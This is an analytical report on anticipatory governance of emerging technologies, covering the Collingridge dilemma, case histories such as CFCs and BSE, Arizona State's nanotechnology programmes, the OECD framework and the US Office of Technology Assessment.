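# Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies and the case for integrated risk research

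## The timing problem, and what counts as a credible risk research programme

Anticipatory governance is the attempt to build the capacity to manage a new technology while people can still manage it. Integrated risk research studies risks across technologies, hazards and academic disciplines together, instead of one at a time. Both deal mainly with technologies whose uses, effects and rules are not yet settled, such as nanotechnology in 2000 and advanced artificial intelligence now. These are called emerging technologies. Both fields also respond to a timing problem that technology policy scholars have recognised since the 1970s.

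### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the problem its best-known form in 1980. Early in a technology's life, a society can still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This happens through what Collingridge called entrenchment. Firms have invested in the technology, other products depend on it, and users have changed their habits, so firms and users have a reason to resist change.

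Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) show both halves of the dilemma. In the 1930s a team at General Motors developed these gases into an industrial product because they were neither flammable nor toxic. They looked safer than the refrigerants they replaced, such as ammonia and methyl chloride, which were dangerous when they leaked. In *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, Schummer (2020) reports that output of the two main CFCs rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974. That year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, break apart under ultraviolet light and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life on land from ultraviolet light, and would remain intact after the reaction, so it could destroy more.

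By then refrigerators, air conditioning, spray cans and foam factories all relied on CFCs. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls ozone-depleting chemicals, on 16 September 1987 (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The damage has lasted for decades since then, and researchers now expect the Antarctic ozone hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). An unusual polar vortex helped to make the 2026 hole so large, but it could have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had not fallen since 2000.

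But people knew more early on than the dilemma implies. Molina and Rowland needed only four months, and all their data came from work that others had already published. One of those people was James Lovelock, who sailed towards Antarctica in 1971 measuring CFCs to trace the movement of air. A British funding panel had rejected the project because its experts thought nobody could measure such low concentrations. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) adds that enough was known from the outset about how long such chemicals last, and how widely they spread, to serve as a warning, because any problem that did appear would take many years to go away. This is a fair point, but the Agency mostly studied cases where harm occurred, and those cannot show how often the same warning signs would have condemned a harmless chemical.

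The second half of the dilemma also has exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control and compares it with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. That record shows that the tension is real but that control does not always fail. Regulators have done well where a new machine produces familiar pollutants, because "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". They have also done well with civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power, where engineers can build in several layers of protection and a limited number of competent organisations run the equipment.

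The same article lists the cases that go badly: newly discovered mechanisms of harm (CFCs in 1974 would count), risks that depend on how people and governments respond to an invention, and capabilities that are broad and poorly defined. Many emerging technologies seem to belong in this group, so the successes with car exhausts and airliners are only somewhat reassuring.

Collingridge's own answer was to keep decisions correctable, which does not depend on better forecasts. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about correctability. Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options alive and to prefer small units to large ones with long lead times. He defined "control cost" as the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. When nobody can know that cost in advance, the option with low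 fixed costs is the better choice, because less is lost if it turns out wrong.

He also described a trap in energy planning called the hedging circle. Planners build for a generous forecast of demand, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. The advice to stay flexible fits power stations well but is harder to apply to software or published knowledge, which others can copy and nobody can easily withdraw.

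### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How far research can soften the dilemma depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. Under risk, in the strict sense, analysts can list every possible outcome and give each one a probability. They can then calculate expected harm by multiplying the size of each harm by its probability and adding the results. Under uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. Under ignorance, the list is incomplete, so the calculation leaves out at least one outcome, and no amount of work on the listed outcomes will reveal it.

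The European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings*, the source of the twelve lessons, gives dated examples of each condition. The last column below is an inference from its case histories.

| Condition | Outcomes | Probabilities | Example | Research that can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Known | Asbestos and lung disease, since 1965 | Measurement and health studies, which sharpen the estimates |
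| Uncertainty | Known | Unknown | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance in people, since 1969 | Experiments and surveys aimed at the suspected harm |
| Ignorance | Unknown | Unknown | CFCs and the ozone layer, before 1974 | Long-term monitoring, curiosity-driven science, exchange between disciplines |

In the case of risk, research improves only the estimate. The danger itself falls when somebody acts.

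Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, shows how targeted research can reduce uncertainty and the consequences of delaying it. After the disease was identified in British cattle in 1986, an obvious question was whether cows passed it to their calves. The government's early position relied on the assumption that they did not. The European Environment Agency recounts that the government kept citing a lack of evidence for such transmission while nobody was looking for any. Researchers began to check only in 1989, and eventually found that transmission did occur.

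Ignorance needs a different approach, because nobody can design a study of a danger that nobody has thought of. Testing whether a refrigerant poisons people will not show what it does thirty kilometres up. An experiment with another purpose confirmed the ozone hole in 1985. A satellite programme dedicated to ozone had already recorded major losses, but the analysts had set the readings aside as suspect, which is a reason not to rely on monitoring alone.

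Sometimes officials lack knowledge that already exists elsewhere. They approved the petrol additive MTBE based on what specialists knew about engines, combustion and air pollution. Information about its persistence and foul taste in water was available, but the appraisal essentially disregarded it. The European Environment Agency calls this institutional ignorance. More laboratory work does little to fix this problem, but discussion between air and water specialists might have helped considerably in the case of MTBE.

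Research can also leave people less sure. A Canadian model of interacting fish species became less predictable as scientists added more biological data, and intensive study of the North American Great Lakes kept raising new questions about why bird populations had crashed. Researchers therefore can't safely promise funders that uncertainty will shrink on schedule.

### A capacity to steer and a supply of knowledge

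The political scientist David Guston gives the standard definition of anticipatory governance in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), as "a broad-based capacity extended through society" to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston builds it from foresight, public engagement, the integration of social and natural science, and the combined use of all three. Foresight here means the structured study of several plausible futures, which differs from prediction. The OECD makes the same distinction, describing anticipation as asking about plausible futures in order to act in the present.

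Integrated risk research supplies some of the knowledge that anticipatory governance can use, but it does not make the decisions. It might establish that two technologies share a weak point, or that a remedy for one hazard makes another worse. Technology assessment is an older practice that studies a technology's likely effects on society in order to inform decisions. It can draw on integrated risk research and inform anticipatory governance.

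The CFC story shows why a society needs both warnings and the ability to act on them. Even the most capable government had no warning to act on until 1974, when one was published in *Nature*. The response then lagged. Production soon fell sharply in the United States, but Schummer notes that it was still growing elsewhere in the early 1980s.

Some writers use the dilemma to argue for building the capacity first. Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, applies it to the possibility that AI systems might become able to feel, and argues that societies should prepare their institutions while the systems are still changing, because proof may arrive too late. The argument works for general preparations, such as a standing expert committee, but it helps much less in deciding which detailed rules to write, because the knowledge needed to write them is missing at this early stage.

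### Five tests of a credible programme

Whether credible programmes of risk research are rare depends on what "credible" means. Here, a programme counts as credible if it meets five tests. The tests are this report's own, although the European agency's case histories lend support to each of them.

1. The programme covers several technologies or hazards. Remedies for one danger often create another: CFCs replaced refrigerants that could burn or poison, and MTBE was an answer to lead in petrol that went on to contaminate groundwater. A team that studies a single product can easily miss the other side of the exchange. These examples all concern chemicals, however, and they do not prove that people should study AI and gene editing together.

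2. It joins natural and social science. American regulators underestimated exposure to MTBE because they underestimated how much petrol station tanks leak, and better tanks still leak when someone installs them badly. British controls on BSE rested on unrealistic assumptions about what slaughterhouses would do. Chemistry and biology alone could not have caught either mistake.

3. It is independent of those who promote the technology. Money is the obvious worry, but Genus and Stirling describe another, which Collingridge called the Kehoe problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. One expert so dominated the field that his findings fixed an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Independence therefore also requires rival groups with the means to contradict each other.

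4. Its funding outlasts one grant cycle. Slow harms show up only in long records, and the records are fragile even when the policy succeeds. In September 2026 the WMO warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, as Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, from 2013, calls for new political and financial institutions to help overcome short-termism.

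5. It has a route to people who decide. In many of the agency's histories adequate information existed well before regulators took decisive action, but it reached them late or they discounted it. A route does not guarantee obedience. Britain's Swann Committee foresaw many of the problems with farm antibiotics in the 1960s and had influence at first, yet its recommendations lost ground over the following decades.

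The third and fifth tests can conflict, since the ministry that decides about a technology may also be funding and promoting it. A more basic objection is that Molina and Rowland, two physical chemists with a grant and four months of reading, would have failed most of these tests, yet they produced perhaps the most important hazard warning in the history of chemistry. The tests therefore do not identify where discoveries come from, but they do show whether a country can rely on somebody to be looking for hazards, which it could not in the case of CFCs.

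People who accept the timing problem disagree about the remedy, and hold four broad views. Some want to build the capacity for anticipation throughout society, among scientists and engineers as much as officials and the public. Others want foresight to be a regular function of government, tied to how ministers and legislators set policy and budgets. A third group calls for a dedicated science of risk that would compare dangers across technologies and study how they interact. Sceptics doubt that looking ahead gives reliable guidance, and some would rather work on keeping technologies easy to correct.

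## View one: anticipation as a capacity spread through society

The idea of building anticipation into society at large comes mainly from Guston and another American scholar of science policy, Daniel Sarewitz, and from the group that later formed around Guston at Arizona State University. They think societies steer technology badly because social scientists and the public usually get involved after researchers and firms have made the important choices. They propose involving both groups while the research is still going on. Nobody then has to foresee the whole outcome, because scientists, officials and citizens each notice a little more about where the work is heading and adjust what they do.

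### Real-time technology assessment

Guston and Sarewitz (2002) set out the first version of this programme in *Real-time technology assessment*. They were reacting to the older technology assessment done by parliamentary offices, such as the one the US Congress had from 1974 to 1995. Assessors there usually had to wait for a political request, and they worked at a distance from the laboratories. Dutch researchers had already tried to improve on this with constructive technology assessment, which feeds likely social effects back to designers as extra design criteria. Real-time technology assessment was meant to go further in that direction by working inside the research itself, through four linked activities. The running example was nanotechnology, the study and design of materials at the atomic scale, on which the US government was spending more than $400 million in 2001.

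In analogical case studies, researchers look at how people responded to earlier technologies that resemble the new one. One such new technology is artificial cells that live on sunlight and might one day deliver drugs or clean up pollution. They could be seen as the next step after prosthetics and organ transplants, or as similar to genetically modified organisms, which the public received quite differently in medicine and in farming. The two comparisons lead to different expectations, so the method depends heavily on choosing the right precedent, as Guston and Sarewitz acknowledge.

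Research mapping is more mechanical. Analysts use publication data, text-mining and interviews to find out who is working on what, and repeat this over the years to spot new collaborations and gaps. A simple count of nanotechnology publications in 1995 already showed a diverse range of researchers with little contact between their fields.

Communication and early warning covers what the public hears and feels about the technology, which researchers study by analysing media coverage and running repeated surveys. Guston and Sarewitz imagined porous crystals that engineers might release into dirty air to soak up pollutants. The crystals would address public concern about air pollution, but people would probably also worry about breathing them in. It is better to learn about that worry before companies have invested in the crystals.

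The last activity, assessment and choice, draws on the other three. Social scientists first draft a scenario of where a laboratory's work could lead. The laboratory's researchers discuss it with members of the public, and the discussion produces altered versions. The researchers then go back to work, perhaps with different questions or applications in mind, while the assessors use interviews and diaries to track whether events follow the original scenario or an altered one. The hypothesis is that talking with lay people changes scientists' choice of research. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what the same laboratory would have done without the discussion.

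Guston and Sarewitz expected two difficulties. First, nanotechnology was already too big for any single assessment, so they proposed pilot projects and hoped others would copy the successful ones, which they thought might take several decades. Second, public concern usually mobilises only after a product reaches the market, so an early discussion might be too abstract to attract participants.

### Anticipation without prediction

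In their 2002 paper, Guston and Sarewitz explained why earlier assessors had settled for advising on consequences by calling technological change "largely unpredictable, and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". But within a few years Guston was directing a centre whose whole strategy was called anticipatory governance.

The change is mostly in vocabulary. In 2002 the two authors took anticipatory governance to require accurate forecasts, which they thought impossible. But they argued in the same paper that societies prepare well for things they cannot predict. Nobody can say far ahead where a hurricane will land, yet building codes and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. Similarly, the Federal Reserve moves interest rates in small steps and watches what happens. Guston (2010) called this kind of preparation anticipation in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*.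 He traced the word to the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand, related it to "capacity", and denied that it meant predicting or expecting. By this definition, a coastal town with good building codes is anticipating hurricanes, whether or not one comes.

The position is close to Collingridge's, but Guston and Sarewitz put more weight on noticing early that a change is needed, and they say that small steps work only where somebody monitors the results. Not everyone accepts the new definition. Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, describes anticipatory governance as preparedness based on knowledge of what may come.

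### The four capacities

*Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) had already set out the capacities that Guston's definition relies on. The Arizona group then had to turn each capacity into something people could do.

For foresight, the group wrote short fictional scenes based on the scientific literature and asked scientists to check them for technical errors. In one scene, a company sequences the DNA in a city's sewage fast enough to track where individuals are. In another, a brain chip loads information into its owner overnight. The group also ran scenario workshops with laboratories, including one developing a tabletop device to find early signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva. Guston reports that the researchers on that project changed their focus as a result.

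While writing the scenes, the group found that nobody had properly worked out what makes a scenario plausible, and it organised an international workshop on the question in 2009. The gap is awkward because a method that doesn't use probability has only plausibility to rely on instead.

Engagement means a two-way exchange between researchers and the public. The Arizona group's efforts ranged from a monthly science café in Phoenix, which drew 40 to 50 people, to the national forum described below. The group also helped with demonstration kits for more than 300 science museums, although these seem closer to teaching than to an exchange.

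Socio-technical integration puts social scientists to work alongside scientists and engineers. It aims for what the group called reflexivity, which nanoHUB's *Toward Anticipatory Governance*, an early talk from the centre, describes as researchers being more aware of the decisions they make on society's behalf. Some of the work is teaching, such as helping doctoral students in science add a chapter on social effects to their dissertations. In another project, a team met a laboratory group five times over a semester to discuss whatever ethical concerns the group raised. The scientists mostly wanted to talk about their research animals, many of them primates. Using animals in research raises a real moral question, but it has little to do with where the scientists' technology might lead. Discussions that follow scientists' own concerns will sometimes turn to such topics.

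Guston argues for doing these activities together because each supplies something the others lack. Citizens cannot discuss a technology that does not exist yet unless someone gives them scenarios, which scientists have to help write. A social scientist in a laboratory needs evidence of what the public values, since otherwise the scientists hear only one visitor's opinions. The centre's study of nanotechnology and the brain combined these activities, using publication data, scenarios, surveys and laboratory partners. In a smaller project, two of its researchers and a class of graduate students worked with Phoenix's planning department on the city's long-term plan. The argument is reasonable, though the people making it were running a large, long-lasting centre of the kind it supports.

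### The trial in Arizona

The US Congress created the chance to try all this with a 2003 law on nanotechnology research, which called for a programme on the technology's social dimensions, attention to social concerns within the research itself, and regular public input. The National Science Foundation (NSF) then invited bids for a single Center for Nanotechnology in Society at about $13 million. It eventually split the money between two centers, giving Arizona State University $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010 and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million.

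After receiving less than half the money it had asked for, Arizona dropped two of its four planned research themes, one on environment, health and safety and the other on equity and political economy. Within five years, a revised equity theme had replaced one on freedom, privacy and security. Guston does not mention environment, health and safety returning. So the main trial of anticipatory governance went ahead without the theme closest to conventional risk research, although other programmes were studying the safety of nanomaterials at the time.

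The analogical case studies also stopped being a separate programme. The centre's four methods programmes covered research mapping, public opinion, scenarios and deliberation, and work inside laboratories.

Guston lists contacts with several federal bodies, among them the Environmental Protection Agency and the Government Accountability Office, and with officials from Belgium to Japan, but he does not point to a regulation or funding decision that they changed. In the report on its fourth year, the centre, CNS-ASU, names "validating anticipatory governance as a richly generative strategic vision" as its major conceptual achievement. "Validating" is a strong word, since the same people had proposed the idea and the phrase claims only that it generated more work. According to the NNI, the federal nanotechnology programme, NSF funded the two centres from 2005 to 2015, which is longer than most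 grants but still a fixed term.

### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The centre's largest public exercise took place in March 2008. It followed the Danish consensus conference, in which a small group of ordinary citizens studies a topic, questions experts and agrees on recommendations. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, describe how they adapted this format for groups in six US states: New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. The groups discussed technologies that might enhance human abilities. Each group met in person for one weekend at the start of the month and another at the end. In between, all six joined nine two-hour online sessions, some of them with experts. Participants read a 61-page briefing, which included the fictional scenes, and received $500 for finishing.

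All six groups doubted that existing regulation was adequate and wanted more public information. Five wanted research money to go to treating disease before enhancing healthy people, and five wanted fair access. Only three raised environmental effects.

The political scientist Michael Cobb, who handled the forum's data, compared questionnaires from before and after. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, reports that the average participant went from four correct answers out of six to more than five. Opinions changed as well:

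| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion on whether benefits exceed risks | 55% | 3% |
| Benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% |
| Risks exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Oppose implants that link one brain to another | 30% | 51% |
| Support implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% |
| Individuals should pay for their own enhancements | 14% | 32% |

The main change was that participants formed opinions, both favorable and unfavorable. They grew wary of particular enhancements but still supported medical uses. This matters to officials who fear that discussing a technology's risks will simply turn the public against it.

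Some of the organisers' figures need careful reading. Hamlett and colleagues report that support for making insurers pay fell from 74% to 55%, but Cobb's table shows a drop from 40% to 38%. The larger fall apparently comes from leaving out the undecided, and the real shift was towards thinking that individuals should pay.

Cobb acknowledges the study's weaknesses. There was no comparison group, so the changes might have come from reading the briefing or talking to friends. What people learned did not predict how their opinions changed. The panel was also unrepresentative: 9% were Republicans, compared with 27% nationally, and 31% had been to graduate school, compared with 9% nationally. Cobb checked whether groups had moved further towards the majority's initial view, a known hazard of group discussion. Only one group had done so on risks and benefits, and the shift was not significant. But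 the groups had only 7 to 14 members each, so the tests could detect only a large shift. Cobb also does not know whether a month of deliberation works better than a cheaper method.

Participants left the forum feeling more capable of taking part in politics, but slightly less confident that their views would affect policy. That result is uncomfortable for an approach meant to spread a capacity for governance through society. The participants had some reason for doubt. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* recounts that recruiters had described the forum as a source of recommendations for policymakers, although it had no formal link to their decisions. In Denmark an official board takes the citizens' report to parliament, whereas the American organisers promised only to circulate the reports. Some of the organisers briefed a congressional caucus a year later.

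Nearly everything known about the forum comes from people who ran it. Cobb's study had the centre's financial support. Guston cites published criticism of the online sessions and of the demands on participants' time, but two of the critics, Daniel Kleinman and Jason Delborne, had led the Wisconsin group. Insiders can be good critics, as Cobb is, but their work cannot replace an outside evaluation.

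### Social scientists in the laboratory

The other main body of evidence comes from Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a set of laboratory studies. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University led it with Guston, on an NSF grant of about $540,000 from April 2009. Fisher had already spent 33 months in one laboratory, and STIR was meant to test whether shorter stays would work in others.

Each study was meant to last twelve weeks. A social scientist, usually a doctoral student, joined a laboratory and regularly asked its researchers a set of questions about whatever they were deciding at the time. The questions covered what problem they were trying to solve, what else they could do, and whom the decision might affect. The social scientist did not bring a list of ethical topics, and the researchers decided whether to change anything.

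*STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) reports that many researchers began by insisting that they made no decisions, and some later changed their minds ("I guess this really is a decision!"). In one laboratory, a discussion of safety led several people to start wearing their lab coats again. In another, a researcher at first dismissed the conversation as a waste of time, then stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous waste. Those at the meeting could not settle the question because the answer depended on policy made elsewhere. A chemist studying how nanoparticles from dishwasher detergent stick to plates switched from the wet cycle to the dry cycle and got much more revealing results.

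Fisher's final report to the NSF covers 30 studies in 13 countries. Researchers came to see their work differently in 93% of them, discussed values more in 83%, and made practical changes in 66%. In 22 studies, the social scientist used the questions to structure the conversations, at least occasionally, and 90% of these studies recorded changes in practice. None of the other 8 studies recorded any.

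That gap is striking, but it does not prove that the questions caused the changes. The social scientists chose whether to use the method, so those who did may have been more enthusiastic about it or worked in more receptive laboratories. The same person also asked the questions and recorded whether anything changed. A fairer test would assign the method at random and have someone else record the changes.

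The changes were also small. They made some laboratories safer and a few more efficient (one group cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process), but none of the published examples shows a laboratory dropping a line of research because of its likely effect on society. A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that only some of the changes had lasted, and that these were the ones that suited the student's own research interests. STIR seems to work when social concerns align with scientific ambition, which is not true of the hard cases for governance.

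Later assessments from outside the project's leadership are few and less positive. Fisher and Guston had cited the work of Anthony Stavrianakis, one of the ten original investigators, as a success because a scientist wary of "ethics" came to accept that it could be compatible with research. *From Anthropologist to Actant (and back to Anthropology)* (Stavrianakis 2015) focuses instead on the unease of the social scientists who took part.

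Ana Viseu, who was not part of STIR, spent three years as the in-house social scientist at an American nanofabrication centre and described the experience in *Designed to fail* (2013). A facility tends to want such a person to observe without disturbing anything, which makes it hard to change how the facility works. In *Caring for Nanotechnology?* (2015), Viseu wrote that these posts were becoming mainstream while their workings and results remained understudied. MacFarlane similarly complains that the literature on real-time technology assessment has mostly dwelt on its perceived benefits. A later European project in the Danube region nonetheless adapted STIR as D-STIR.

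The Arizona work provides decent evidence that the activities are possible. Ordinary people can form considered views on technologies that barely exist, and scientists will talk about the social side of their work if someone asks good questions. It provides much weaker evidence that any technology turned out differently as a result.

### Responsible innovation and the case for looking beyond risk

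In 2013 three scholars based in Britain, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, extended the view into a framework with four dimensions, which they called responsible innovation. Anticipation, inclusion and reflexivity correspond roughly to foresight, engagement and the self-awareness that socio-technical integration is meant to produce. The fourth, responsiveness, means that a research project or its funder must be able to change course in response to findings from the other three. This partly fills the gap that the citizens' forum had exposed.

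The framework's main example was a British geoengineering project that planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high, to test equipment that might someday spray sunlight-reflecting particles. The funders would release the money for the test only if the team met five criteria. Two were conventional requirements to manage the risks and obey the regulations. Under the other three, the team had to explain the project's purpose clearly, consider its possible future uses, and find out what the public thought. The funders delayed the test so that the team could do more on these three. The project's leader cancelled it in 2012, partly over a patent application that raised a conflict of interest and partly because no rules existed for such experiments. The framework therefore deserves only some of the credit for stopping the test. Still, the funders had delayed an experiment for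 reasons other than safety, and the Arizona trial had not led to any such delay.

The case also shows why holders of this view want to look beyond risk. A risk assessment would have found almost nothing to object to in spraying a little water from a balloon, but people worried about where the research was going and who would control it. Similarly, the police could use the machine in the sewage scene to follow people around the city even if it worked perfectly and injured nobody. Participants in the 2008 forum raised this sort of concern without much prompting. Hamlett and colleagues concluded that oversight should cover access, fairness and civil rights as well as health and the environment.

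Guston adds a practical reason for looking beyond safety. Debates about new technologies tend to narrow to a choice between going ahead and banning them, with calls for a moratorium until somebody has proved the technology safe. Asking broader questions allows a wider range of responses, which can include licences, liability rules, standards, patents, treaties and protest.

This breadth forces a programme with a fixed budget to choose between questions that experiments can answer, such as whether a nanoparticle damages lungs, and questions about a technology's purposes, which people can argue about indefinitely. When Arizona had to choose, it cut environment, health and safety. Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, published later in *Social Studies of Science*, replies to three other criticisms: that nanotechnology is too indistinct to govern, that the public knows almost nothing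 about it, and that social scientists who work so closely with laboratories become complicit in their hubris. He concludes that anticipatory governance may not be a complete solution, but that it can help to bend technology towards humane ends.

Guston is also candid about what spreading the capacity through a whole society would require. The centre had shown that a national citizens' forum was feasible, but it could not say who would run one to influence policy. The methods need large and steady funding. Scientists, officials and the public would have to distinguish foresight from prediction and treat social scientists as partners. Guston's model for a change on this scale is the commercialisation of American university research after the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which took hold although academics had not much liked the idea. The comparison is less encouraging than he makes it sound, because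 Bayh-Dole offered universities income from their patents, while Guston lists finding incentives for anticipatory governance, and a political coalition to support them, among the problems still to solve.

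## View two: anticipation as a function of government

People who hold the second view would give the state most of the work of looking ahead. The state would also run a national citizens' forum, and Guston could not say who would do that in a way that influenced policy. They want to tie foresight directly to the work of the officials and legislators who write policy and set budgets. They worry less about what scientists notice in the laboratory than about governments that react late, even when some of their own staff foresaw the problem.

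### Fuerth's proposal

One of the fullest proposals is Leon Fuerth's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2009). Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, thought the US government produced plenty of foresight but used little of it. The National Intelligence Council's long-range forecasts, for instance, took years and sometimes involved hundreds of scholars, but had little apparent effect on officials' thinking. Several White House offices did their own long-term work, but they rarely combined it and set it aside with each new crisis.

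Fuerth therefore designed a system with four parts, and producing foresight is only the first. Analysts would watch for early signs of change, turn them into alternative scenarios and test policies against those scenarios. They would need protection when their findings were unwelcome, and they would need officials to ask them good questions.

The second part is networked government. Departments divide work by legal mandate, but problems such as pandemics span several mandates. Fuerth wanted the White House to build task forces around a mission and to move staff and money to them as the mission changed.

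The third is feedback. Every policy sent to the president for approval would come with a list of information to monitor, performance measures fixed in advance, and periodic audits by an independent team. The last part is an administrative culture in which officials question their own assumptions. Fuerth expected this to take years and to require changes in how civil servants are promoted. His model was the US armed forces, which had worked hard to teach separate services to plan together.

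The feedback proposal seems the strongest of the four because it doesn't depend on accurate forecasts. A government that has agreed beforehand what failure would look like can notice it sooner, which is close to what Collingridge wanted from correctable decisions. Fuerth had some doubts about foresight himself and, writing during the financial crisis, asked what it could offer beyond the advice to expect surprises. His design rests on experience in government and on theories of complex systems, and nobody had tried it as a whole.

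### The OECD framework

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) turns similar ideas into general guidance for governments. The OECD is a forum where mostly wealthy democracies compare policies, and the framework does not bind them. It has five elements, each with several possible tools:

| Element | What governments should do | One tool |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Agree what a technology should serve, and apply this from the research agenda to the product | Forums where different communities debate priorities |
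| Foresight and technology assessment | Find important developments early and study their likely effects | Horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of change |
| Engagement | Involve the public and affected groups before the main choices | Citizens' assemblies |
| Adaptive regulation | Revise rules as evidence comes in | Regulatory sandboxes, where firms test a product under a regulator's supervision |
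| International cooperation | Share evidence and develop common norms | Joint technical standards |

The OECD's *Tools for agility* (2025) describes how the British government's science office does horizon scanning. Every week, staff go through scientific journals, reports and some social media and shortlist developments that could matter. A larger group of analysts reviews the list and may send the most important items to senior policymakers in an early warning brief. To engage the public, Germany's research ministry brought together about 50 citizens between November 2021 and March 2022. Their 25 recommendations on public participation in research fed into the ministry's later strategy on the subject.

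Officials using the framework are also meant to start with a quick diagnosis, since some technologies need a wide public debate and others need no action yet. This is sensible because few governments could apply the whole framework to every technology. A harder problem is that the framework is meant to stimulate innovation as well as manage its risks. A ministry trying to build a national quantum industry has a reason not to look too closely for risks.

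*Strategic intelligence tools for emerging technology governance* (Robinson and Doherty, 2025), an OECD primer for officials who are new to these methods, covers five of them: horizon scanning, strategic foresight, expert-driven technology assessment, participatory technology assessment and text mining. Officials can use strategic foresight to look for a policy that would work in several different futures. Participatory technology assessment includes citizens. Text mining uses software to find patterns in scientific papers and patents.

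SwissCore's *Governance of Emerging Technologies*, a summary of the primer, explains when each method helps. All five are useful when a government is deciding what a policy should achieve. Horizon scanning and text mining contribute little to designing the policy but become useful again for monitoring it once it is in force.

Science ministers welcomed the framework at an OECD meeting in 2024. The clearest applications since then come from the OECD. Its *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* lists a toolkit that the OECD built around the five elements for neurotechnology (devices that monitor or influence the brain). It also lists a tool, developed with the World Health Organization, for assessing new health technologies.

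National governments do use the methods. *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, an OECD guide from 2026, draws on 129 exercises from between 2020 and 2025. Germany has a dashboard that tracks more than 90 technologies. Japan's science policy institute searches parliamentary minutes, press releases and grant databases for its foresight surveys, and policymakers referred to the 2019 survey when they prepared the country's sixth science plan. But that survey predates the framework, and the 129 exercises start four years before it, so neither is good evidence that the framework changed what governments do. The OECD's *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology* (2026) finds that governments are adopting anticipatory principles in that field, though unevenly.

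### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972, was the best-known attempt to give a legislature its own assessors. Members of Congress felt outmatched by the executive branch, which proposed most new technology programmes and also supplied the expert witnesses. Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees too often took advice from the scientists who would spend the money.

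According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the new office had to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. A study could begin only if a committee chair or the board requested it, or if the director initiated it in consultation with the board. The law barred the office from running laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped the office's staff at 143 for most of its last decade, so the office relied heavily on contractors.

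Staff and contractors first worked out a study's scope with help from outside panels. They then gathered evidence from experts and interested groups, had the draft peer reviewed, and published a report that set out options without recommending one. The process could take 18 months or more.

The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* describes an OTA study of explosives. In 1980 Congress was considering whether to make manufacturers add chemical markers to their explosives so that police could trace a bomb from its debris. The manufacturers said the markers were expensive and would not work. OTA found that the markers could help the police, but it also found grounds for concern about safety and cost. Congress dropped the requirement, as the manufacturers had wanted, but because of OTA's study it did not have to rely on their claims.

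Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, after it had produced about 750 reports and papers. The Republicans had just won control of both houses and promised to cut spending. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, said OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. The closure saved $22 million a year and eliminated 200 jobs, according to *Congress’ Own ‘Think Tank’ Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

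Others blamed the office's slowness. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often arrived well after the decision. Many conservatives also thought the office was biased, largely because of its work on President Reagan's planned missile shield. A 1984 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of trying to discredit the plan but praised its quality control. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, replied that the staff could see the shield would not work as claimed and had said so.

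A more mundane explanation is that the office had few supporters. Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon (2005), in *The Future of Technology Assessment*, point out that it took requests only from committee chairs, so ordinary members had little direct contact with it.

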